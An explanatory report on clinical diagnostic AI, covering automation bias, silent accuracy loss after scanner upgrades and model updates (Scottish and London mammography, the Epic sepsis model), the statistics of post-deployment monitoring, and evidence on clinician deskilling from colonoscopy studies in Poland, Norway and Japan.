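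Help from a language model also improved more diagnoses than it worsened in one study. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists drew conclusions from the written findings of brain scans with help from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. They changed their diagnosis in 128 of 500 cases, 104 times for the better and 24 times for the worse. They had been right in 386 cases before they saw the model's output, so they lost about 6% of their right answers. This figure isn't comparable to the 28% in the ear study, because the 386 cases include all those in which DeepSeek-R1 was also right.

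The effect also occurs outside experiments, with real patients and errors that the computer actually made. Hospitals have used computer readings of electrocardiograms for decades. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

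Not every trial has found harm. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, a randomised study from 2021, gave some physicians an AI-generated list of possible diagnoses. When the list omitted the correct diagnosis, 30.7% of answers were correct with the list and 38.6% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about 22 points of harm to 6 points of benefit. The trial is therefore weak evidence against an effect as large as that seen in the Nottingham readers, and no evidence against a moderate one. A list may also be less misleading than a single firm answer because it offers several possibilities.

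Together, these studies make it likely that wrong advice worsens clinicians' diagnoses in the cases where it occurs, and that the most dramatic figures, such as the fall to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, overstate what most clinics would see. Clinicians cannot solve the problem just by trusting the tool less. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) raise the opposite concern in the title of *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. When clinicians in the ear study disagreed with the AI, their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of the 104 cases where they overruled it, compared with 379 of the 395 where they gave way. A general instruction to be more sceptical would have lost far more correct diagnoses than it gained, unless the clinicians could also tell in which 16 of those 395 cases to reject the AI's advice.

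## How does a validated model become wrong without anyone noticing?

Clinicians can reject bad advice more easily if they know where their AI tool tends to go wrong. They learn this from published tests and from working with the tool, but the knowledge goes out of date when the tool's errors change. Errors can change even when the software stays the same, because of distribution shift, a change in patients, equipment or practice that makes current cases differ from those the developers used to build and test the model. A failure is silent if accuracy falls but the output still looks normal.

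### What can change around a model

A new scanner, or new software in an old one, can change the contrast, sharpness or noise of the images a model receives. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* describes a study in which Verboom and colleagues simulated five common image-quality problems on 80 mammograms. The problems affected two commercial AI systems more than they affected 13 expert radiologists. A new kind of patient also changes the inputs. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), a guide for British hospitals, cites a 2022 warning from the American College of Radiology about software that failed to detect bleeding in a child's head. Very few imaging tools are approved for use in children.

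The frequency of a disease can change while the images stay the same. Suppose that software flags pneumonia on chest X-rays with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In January, when 200 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia, it flags 260 patients, 180 of whom (69%) have it. In July, when 50 of every 1,000 have pneumonia, it flags 140, 45 of whom (32%) have it. Clinicians who learnt in January how far to trust a flag would trust it too much in July.

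The link between signs and disease can also change. Suppose a model treats an order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. If the hospital then tells its doctors to give antibiotics at the slightest suspicion of sepsis, many more patients without it will have an order, so an order will be weaker evidence of sepsis than it was in the training data. A related problem arises if staff start to record sepsis more readily for billing, because a model retrained on those records will learn to identify a different group of patients.

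### Mammography software and a newer X-ray machine

Breast screening in Scotland provides a well-documented case of changed inputs. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (2023), De Vries and colleagues ran a commercial program called Mia on 55,916 screening examinations from NHS Grampian, dating from 2016 to 2019. Human readers had already made the decisions, so the software did not affect any woman's care. Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and its vendor, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had set the threshold for recall at 0.1117. At that threshold Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%.

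The model could still tell films with cancer from films without it. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.95, meaning a randomly chosen film with cancer had a 95% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. The threshold was the problem, and the vendor calculated a new one from 16,204 of the service's examinations.

The new threshold also exposed a jump in Mia's recall rate on four of the five X-ray units, on a different date for each. The researchers found from technical data stored with the images that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the units' own software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Nobody had changed Mia, but its monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the upgrade and from 23.8% to 38.6% after it, while the first human reader's rate stayed below 10%.

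The vendor then set a separate threshold for each version of the X-ray software. On examinations not used to set the thresholds, Mia would now have recalled 13.0% of women and found 277 of 303 screen-detected cancers. The first reader recalled 5.4% and found 261.

British practice has changed since those films were taken. Regulations in force since October 2024 require hospitals to keep a register of software that helps interpret X-ray images, including the current version and the year they installed it. In its guidance, the Royal College uses the Grampian case to argue for new checks after every scanner or software update, but wrongly describes the software as in live use at the time.

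A similar problem arose in a more recent test of another company's model. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 older NHS examinations. It found more cancers than the first human reader (54.1% sensitivity versus 43.7%), with only slightly lower specificity. These sensitivities look low because the researchers also counted cancers found up to 39 months after the examination.

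Between November 2023 and February 2024, the team ran the system at 12 London sites without showing its output to the readers. They had set its thresholds using examinations from about 2016. After roughly two weeks, the system was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service, where first readers recalled 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where first readers recalled 5.3%. The team adjusted the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, while first readers recalled 4.7% at both services. The target was to stay within two percentage points of the first reader, so the system was still well outside it at the second service.

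Newer X-ray machines were probably part of the cause. In the older examinations, the system had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, compared with 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor, the Lorad Selenia. Grampian also used the Selenia Dimensions, while Mia's developers had calibrated it on the Lorad Selenia, so the same change of machine caused problems for two unrelated models. In London, the mix of patients had also changed over the eight years, and human readers had become less likely to recall healthy women. As in Scotland, the model ranked films as well as before, but the old threshold no longer suited them.

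### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a validated model had a different cause. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019.

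Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model also identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not already treated promptly with antibiotics, so its alerts rarely gave doctors useful new information.

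The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the discrepancy to how Epic defined sepsis. According to Karandeep Singh, who led the work, Epic identified cases partly from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learnt to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but he considered its definition of sepsis unhelpful to hospitals, which had relied on that analysis as validation. The model may have performed just as poorly on its first day in Michigan, so its accuracy had not necessarily drifted.

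Michigan was also only one site, and other external validations of the first version found AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a nine-hospital study suggesting that sepsis models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill and sepsis may be rarer.

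Epic has since replaced the model with a second version, which *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* dates to November 2022. The new version learns from each hospital's own records and uses an international definition of sepsis that requires signs of organ dysfunction. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The 2021 result therefore doesn't show how well the second version performs. But Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version, while 95 used the second.

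The new version still needs local checks. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would need an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia would need 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or get far too many alerts. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alerted patients had sepsis. The study also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because the patients became septic within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against using the score that early.

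### When the vendor updates the model

A vendor can also change a model's errors by replacing the model, and regulators increasingly allow this without a new approval. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), both the EU's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on planned changes require manufacturers to describe in advance how they will collect data and retrain the model, and to monitor its quality in real use.

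An update can improve a model overall but make it worse for some patients. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography program, on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 689 of the 737 cancers that screening had found, compared with 642 for the older one. Fifty-eight cancers gained the top score and 11 lost it. Ten of those 11 were invasive, and six of the ten were of the most aggressive grade.

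The exchange is clearer among interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. The older version gave the top score to 90 of 200 and the newer one to 89. Although the total barely changed, 23 cancers gained the top score and 24 lost it. A radiologist who had learnt which cancers the older version missed would have to learn this again for the newer one, and might not know that the missed cancers had changed.

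A fixed set of films with known diagnoses allows a quick check of an update. In *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography*, Taib and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of another program, Lunit Insight MMG, on 600 cases from PERFORMS, the scheme that tests human readers in British breast screening. The AUC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new, with no significant difference. Such a test can reveal a serious fault before the update reaches any patient. But it needs to compare results case by case as well as on average, and because the films are old, it cannot detect problems caused by a clinic's new scanner.

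### Why nobody notices

A model that has become inaccurate still returns a score, a mark or an unmarked image in the usual format. The Royal College's guidance includes an illustrative case in which a radiographer notices bleeding on a child's head scan but alerts nobody, assuming that the triage software will move the scan up the queue. The software was not designed for children, so the scan waits for several hours among the routine ones. To the staff, the missing alert looks the same as a normal result. Some tools can withhold an answer on unfamiliar cases, but many give an answer for any input.

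The clinic also doesn't find out promptly when a diagnosis is wrong. If the software and the radiologist both miss a breast cancer, the woman gets a normal result, and the mistake may surface only when she finds a lump or attends her next screening, which in Britain is three years later. If she moves away, the clinic may never learn of it. After a sepsis alert, early antibiotics may cure the infection before anyone can tell whether sepsis would have developed.

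Both mammography models described above produced too many recalls, which made the problem easy to see. If the new machines had lowered the scores instead, the software would have recalled fewer women and missed more cancers, and busy staff might have welcomed the shorter list. The documented cases therefore probably overrepresent failures that cause false alarms. Human readers in both studies also worked without seeing the AI's output, so the researchers had an independent recall rate to compare with the AI's.

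Many audits in ordinary use lack that independence. They treat the radiologist's final report as the correct answer, but because of automation bias the report partly reflects what the software showed. Suppose that a model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, that radiologists confirm every cancer it marks, and that they find 39% of those it misses, as the median reader in the Nottingham study did. Of 1,000 cancers, the model originally marks 900 and the radiologists find another 39. Measured against their reports, its sensitivity is 900/939, or 96%. After the decline it marks 800 and they find another 78, which gives 800/878, or 91%. The audit shows only about half of the fall, and the worsened model's measured sensitivity is still higher than the original's true sensitivity of 90%. If the radiologists found none of the cancers the model missed, its measured sensitivity would always be 100%.

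Override rates, the share of cases in which clinicians reject the AI's output, are misleading for a similar reason. If the AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases, and clinicians reject half of its wrong outputs and 1% of its right ones, they make about 35 overrides. If a year later the AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, but clinicians trust it more and reject only a quarter of its wrong outputs and still 1% of its right ones, they make 34. The override rate has hardly changed, but the number of wrong outputs they accept has tripled from 25 to 75.

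A rising override rate may also mean that the model has deteriorated or that clinicians have become more suspicious of it. The Royal College sensibly suggests that a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% between two audits should prompt a review of the cases, but a steady rate is no evidence that the model is still accurate.

### How a clinic can find out

Monitoring starts with input statistics. For each examination, the clinic records the scanner model, software version, image settings, and the patient's age and route of referral, then compares them with the cases used to test the model. This check could have flagged Grampian's software upgrade on the day it happened. It would not have shown whether the upgrade mattered, and most upgrades presumably don't. It can also miss a change in what a sign means if the sign remains as common as before.

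The next check is the distribution of the model's scores, or simply the share of cases it flags. A large shift becomes clear within days or weeks. If a model that normally flags 10% of women starts to flag 30%, it will flag about 60 of 200 examinations instead of 20, far more than chance would explain. Smaller changes take longer to distinguish from ordinary variation, and Kelly and colleagues saw large swings from week to week.

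A loss of sensitivity barely changes the share of women a model flags. If six in every 1,000 women have cancer, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% means 0.6 fewer flags per 1,000 examinations. A model that flagged 100 women per 1,000 would then flag 99.4, a difference too small to detect.

To find missed disease, the clinic needs readings that the AI has not influenced. Clinicians can read a sample of cases with the AI's output hidden, and an expert can settle the cases where they and the AI disagree. This takes weeks or months, depending on the number of cases. It detects false alarms well and finds lesions that the AI misses but the reader sees, though not those that both miss. A random sample of 1,000 screening examinations contains only about six cancers, so the clinic would learn little about sensitivity unless it added known cancers to the sample.

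The simplest audit in the Royal College's guidance on software that detects a collapsed lung covers only the X-rays that the AI flagged, so it can measure how many flags are right but cannot find missed cases. A fuller version looks for them in the radiologists' reports. The College recommends starting in "shadow mode", with the output hidden from clinicians, and repeating the audit once the tool is in use. It adds that a clinic looking only for change over time may not need an expert to settle every case, provided it uses the same method each time. But clinicians' reliance on the tool may have changed between audits, as in the override example, so they still need to read some X-rays without the AI.

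The most reliable check, but also the slowest, links each output to the patient's eventual diagnosis through biopsy results, later scans or a cancer registry. It can reveal errors that the AI and the clinicians both made. Biopsies of recalled women may settle the diagnosis within weeks, but in Britain interval cancers take up to three years to appear. Stopping early makes the model look more accurate than it is. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the Google system's sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at that screening, but 54.1% when they counted cancers found over the full 39 months.

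### How many cancers it takes

Even with perfect follow-up, a clinic needs enough cancers to distinguish a real decline from bad luck. Let p₀ be the sensitivity established when the clinic adopted the model and p₁ the lower value it wants to be able to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, the number of cancers needed is approximately

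n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

For a fall from 90% to 80%, this is (0.588 + 0.336)² / 0.01, or 86 cancers. At six cancers per 1,000 women, close to the rate in the Norwegian data, the clinic must screen about 14,000 women to see that many. The table also shows how long this would take at a service the size of Grampian's, which contributed about 18,600 examinations a year to the study by de Vries and colleagues.

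| Fall in sensitivity | Cancers needed | Women screened | Time at a service of Grampian's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 24 | 4,000 | 3 months |
| 90% to 80% | 86 | 14,300 | 9 months |
| 90% to 85% | 316 | 52,700 | 34 months |

These times exclude the wait for the diagnoses and assume that the clinic knows the original sensitivity exactly. If it has to estimate that from an earlier sample of the same size, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% requires about 199 cancers in each sample, or about 33,000 women before the change and as many after it. The London trial, with 12 sites and 9,266 women, found 73 cancers in total. It was large enough to reveal a doubled recall rate but too small to detect a ten-point loss of sensitivity reliably.

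Checking whether a model fails a particular group of patients requires enough cancers within that group to measure the model's sensitivity. Kelly and colleagues estimate that 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group would be enough to measure it to within five percentage points, and that 10,000 to 15,000 examinations would supply them. That number of examinations seems too low. At the rate in their older data, about 7.6 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, it would take roughly 20,000 to 26,000 examinations.

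### How many hospitals check their models

Most American hospitals report some checking of their predictive AI. The US government's health-technology office, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias and 79% monitored it after installation, according to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025). But a hospital could be counted in these figures after checking a single model, and ASTP found that fewer hospitals checked all or most of their models.

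Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports on an earlier survey that asked a stricter question. The survey found that 61% of hospitals that used predictive models in 2023 had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. The difference between 61% and 82% may reflect progress, the different wording, or both. Neither survey shows how good the checks were, and a hospital that looks at override rates once a year could truthfully report that it monitors its model.

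In a 2024 survey, 48% of European radiology departments already used clinical AI, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *EU AI Act brings radiology AI oversight into daily practice*. An opinion paper described in the same article argues that checking this AI is difficult because departments have no standard definition of an audit, few outside university hospitals have staff with the statistical training to do one, and few have databases that link the AI's output to patients' outcomes.

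Hospitals can also learn from failures elsewhere. In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*), although the network can only collect errors that somebody has noticed.

De Vries and colleagues doubted that many screening centres had enough data or expertise to recalibrate a model themselves, and proposed a national framework. Pooling data would considerably shorten the wait for faults that affect every centre, such as a bad vendor update. Ten services of Grampian's size would together screen 14,000 women in about four weeks. Pooling would help less with a scanner upgrade at a single hospital, which would still have to rely on its own input records, recall rates and unassisted readings.

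## Do clinicians lose the ability to diagnose without the AI?

Unassisted readings are a useful check on a model only if the clinicians who make them can still diagnose well on their own. Deskilling, in which clinicians lose an ability by relying on a tool, could prevent that. So could never-skilling, in which trainees don't acquire the ability because they have always had the tool.

Many clinicians worry about losing skills. Ipsos surveyed 355 American clinicians in March 2026 for Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical reference software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses worried about deskilling. The American Medical Association also surveyed physicians in 2026,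 according to AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* reports that 88% of respondents were at least mildly concerned about losing skills, and 70% were "very" or "somewhat" concerned about today's students and residents.

Diagnostic Imaging describes another survey in which only 39% expressed concern about over-reliance and a resulting loss of skill. Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap, since even slight worry counts as being "at least mildly" concerned. None of these surveys measured skill.

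### The fall in Poland

Most of the argument about deskilling in medicine concerns one study of colonoscopy. Sánchez searched the literature for the 2026 review and found no direct evidence of skill loss anywhere else. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that installed CADe software from Olympus in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that turned the software on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors still did part of their work without it. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

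In the three months before the software arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, an ADR of 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, on days without the software, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had not expected such a large or consistent drop.

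The study compares two periods, so anything else that changed in the winter of 2021–22 could also have lowered the rate. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the ADR, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the estimate, but the centres had no recorded reason for more than a third of patients' examinations, and people from a waiting list may differ in ways other than age and sex.

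In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) points out that the researchers also lacked withdrawal times, or how long each endoscopist inspected the bowel while drawing the instrument out. Endoscopists with many more patients to see may have looked for less time.

The fall also varied widely between centres. The published counts imply that the ADR dropped by 12 points at the centre that started highest (39.7%), by 8 points at the next highest, and by about 4 points and 1 point at the other two. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could explain the large drops, since a centre that has an unusually good three months will probably have a more ordinary three months next. This would explain why the centres that started highest fell furthest, but not why all four fell.

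The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a change that chance could easily explain. The five women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections, which is odd if exposure to the software harms endoscopists in general. But with so few doctors, the difference between the women and the men may also be due to chance.

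The study's secondary outcomes did not decline significantly, but this is weaker evidence against a real loss of skill than it sounds, although *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* repeats the criticism that the two are hard to reconcile. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a 20% drop, which is almost the same proportion as the fall in the ADR. The result missed statistical significance (p = 0.07) because the number of adenomas varies so much between patients. Advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. But the confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.03, so the endoscopists could have been missing nearly half of them without the study detecting it.

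### The rate with the software on

The endoscopists' results with AI are a more serious problem for the deskilling interpretation. In the second period, they found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%) on days with AI. That rate is above the 22.4% without AI in the same months, but below the 28.4% before AI was introduced. If the only change had been the addition of a helpful tool, the assisted rate should have been higher than the earlier unassisted one.

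Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same device raised the ADR by about a fifth. If it did so in Poland, a rough calculation from the assisted rate of 25.3% gives an unassisted rate of about 21%, slightly below the 22.4% that the endoscopists actually achieved without it. If the gain was a tenth, closer to the one at the Veterans hospitals, the calculation gives 23%. In either case, a change in patients, season or workload that affected assisted and unassisted colonoscopies alike could explain nearly all of the fall, and little of it would be due to deskilling.

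Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that exposure to AI lowered unassisted performance. They also suggest that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of CADe because the endoscopists who examined the control patients were already used to it. Zhou replies that one would have to check whether the endoscopists in each trial's control group had used CADe before.

Reliance may also lower the assisted rate. The software can mark only what the camera shows, and an endoscopist who has become less thorough will leave more of the bowel out of view. The Polish data are not enough to separate this effect from a change in the patients. In their reply to published letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori fairly described the study as designed to generate hypotheses.

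### What happened in Norway when the software went away

Mori also worked on the study that most directly challenges the Polish result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they had CADe, while they used it, and after it was removed. Each endoscopist aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase, and together they performed 5,013. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. It classed endoscopists as inexperienced if they had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies in their careers when it began, and as experienced if they had done more.

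| Endoscopists | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal | Odds ratio, after removal compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The inexperienced endoscopists did better with the software, and neither group was clearly better or worse after losing it than before they had it. These odds ratios adjust for differences between endoscopists, but not between patients. The adjustment almost removes the inexperienced group's rise from 31.9% to 36.3%, as the last column shows. The three endoscopists with the lowest starting rates performed only 56 of that group's 476 colonoscopies in the final phase, which pushed up the average. Among the experienced endoscopists, three improved and three got worse.

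But CADe had not helped the experienced group even while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of these doctors may have disliked the software and used it half-heartedly. Doctors who ignore a tool don't come to rely on it, so their steady performance without it is weak evidence about doctors who do.

### How far Poland and Norway disagree

The Norwegian interval for experienced endoscopists, 0.76 to 1.12, excludes the Polish central estimate of 0.69. If both studies were measuring the same effect, it is unlikely to be as large as it appeared in Poland. But the Polish interval extends to 0.89, so odds ratios between 0.76 and 0.89 are compatible with both studies. An effect in that range would lower the ADR from the Polish rate of 28.4% to between 23% and 26%. The difference between the two estimates could also be due to chance, since a rough test gives p = 0.07. The results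 are therefore consistent with a modest decline in both countries, or with no decline in Norway and a Polish drop caused by a change in patients.

The Polish and Norwegian studies may not have measured the same effect. The Polish adenoma detection rate counted adenomas of any size. The Norwegian measure left out polyps under 5 mm, which are the least dangerous, so it would miss a decline confined to them. It also included the flat serrated lesions that the Polish measure omitted. The studies used different software too, Olympus's ENDO-AID in Poland and Medtronic's GI Genius in Norway.

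The most interesting difference is that the Polish endoscopists were alternating between days with and without AI when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegians were measured after they had stopped using CADe altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect, if real, may wear off after endoscopists stop using the tool.

People often use the word "deskilling" for two different explanations of why clinicians do worse without the AI. One is a lapse of vigilance. An endoscopist who has got used to software drawing a box around anything important may search less actively, while still being able to spot a flat polyp. This could set in within weeks, should be worst just after the software is turned off, and might be cured by a few days of work without it. The other is a loss of skill. The endoscopist may have become worse at recognising polyps, in which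 case searching harder would help only partly, and recovery would need renewed practice.

For the Polish endoscopists, a lapse of vigilance is much more plausible than a loss of skill. The study includes an average of about 39 assisted colonoscopies per doctor, and the doctors continued to do nearly as many without assistance. Few people would so quickly lose a perceptual skill they had built up over almost three decades. Zhou also describes an experiment in which viewers' eyes travelled less far across colonoscopy videos when CADe was on. But that experiment measured gaze with the software running, and *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* notes that nobody yet knows whether changes in focus or gaze explain the lower ADR without CADe.

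### Three years in Japan

If alternating between assisted and unassisted work makes endoscopists less vigilant, it should also have done so at the Japanese centre studied in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025). From 2021 to 2023, the centre had CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. The researchers matched 2,356 patients from the rooms with CADe to 2,356 similar patients from the rooms without it. They tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total of successes and failures against a target rate. A lasting change in detection changes the slope of this total.

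Detection without CADe did not decline over the three years. Endoscopists who started with an ADR of 25% or more improved in the rooms without the software, and those who started lower stayed about the same. This is the longest follow-up so far, and endoscopists alternated between working with and without CADe, much as in the Polish study, so the result is evidence against a general lapse of vigilance.

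This result does not rule out a loss of skill. Endoscopists may improve over three years for many reasons, and no comparison group went without CADe throughout, so a larger gain could hide a loss. Pedersen and colleagues make this point about the Japanese study and concede that it applies to their own. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but warned that the study took place at a single centre and included no beginners, and that some of the researchers had helped to develop the software.

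A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that endoscopists in the Japanese study also found more large adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, in the rooms without CADe. The letter suggests that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. But experienced endoscopists with a working tool seem unlikely to miss half of all invasive cancers, which are usually much easier to see than small polyps. Sicker patients may have ended up in the rooms without CADe despite the matching, which would also have raised the unassisted detection rate. This would not by itself produce an upward trend, but it is a reason to be less confident in the comparison.

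None of these studies followed clinicians who had used AI for every case over many years. The experienced Norwegians were working without CADe again within about a year of joining the trial, and the Japanese endoscopists continued to do some procedures without it throughout. In other occupations, the clearest losses followed much longer dependence. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When their firm lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In aviation, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, automation leaves pilots' manual skills mostly intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation and work out what has gone wrong. If diagnosis resembles flying, clinicians' ability to reason about an unusual patient may decline sooner than their skill with an endoscope,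 and detection rates would not show that decline.

### Trainees who have never worked without it

When a trained clinician loses a skill, their current performance can be compared with their earlier record. For this reason, *AI as Teammate* (2026), a framework for medical training, calls deskilling the most visible of the harms to skill. It also considers deskilling the simplest to treat in principle, because the clinician can resume the practice that AI displaced. But a trainee who has always used CADe has only an assisted detection rate, which may look excellent without showing how much of it is due to the trainee's own skill.

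The argument that AI may cause never-skilling starts from how people learn to diagnose. They guess, find out whether they were right, and gradually build up a stock of patterns. *Deskilling dilemma* argues that learners who work from explicit cues perform well while the cues are familiar, but worse when the cues are absent or misleading. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that endoscopists who use CADe come to look for the software's marks instead of for polyps, and that trainees may never develop the systematic visual search of a good endoscopist.

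Being unable to diagnose without the AI could matter even when it is running. In the breast-imaging experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, advanced residents were resistant to wrong advice, perhaps because they had worked through cases for themselves. If so, people who train with the answer always on the screen may not acquire that resistance, though nobody has tested this.

The best experiments on learning with AI come from outside medicine. In a randomised trial by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, which Lenharo describes, 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. The assisted engineers averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did especially badly on questions about finding errors. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises an experiment in which unrestricted AI help improved high-school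 students' performance in mathematics practice but lowered their scores when they later worked without it. A version designed to guide students through the work avoided most of the harm. The effect on learning therefore seems to depend on which parts of the work the tool leaves to the learner.

Learners' scores with AI help can also overstate what they can do without it. In the puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had never asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so this gap does not show that the help held them back. But the users' speed with AI overstated their later speed without it, and a hospital that certifies trainees on their assisted performance could similarly overestimate how well they diagnose alone.

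Some evidence is more encouraging. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But students using a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, and a tool that proposes a diagnosis can take over the equivalent step from the clinician.

Medical studies of trainees have mostly measured how much AI helps while they are using it. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* reports that AI raised the sensitivity of junior residents in Singapore from 56.9% to 61.6%, and that of senior residents from 55.4% to 64.1%. These figures would be the same whether the residents were learning from the tool or only relying on it.

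A few studies have looked at AI as a teacher. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes one in which 12 residents learnt to classify breast ultrasound images. In the test that followed, those who trained with computer-aided diagnosis software averaged 52, those taught by experts averaged 54, and those who studied alone averaged 38. With four residents in each group, this shows at most that learning with software can be better than studying alone. *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* reports a trial that randomised 82 students to an hour of training on dental X-rays, with or without AI, and tested them all without AI the next day. This is the right kind of test, but no score after a single hour of training could show what happens to students who use AI for years.

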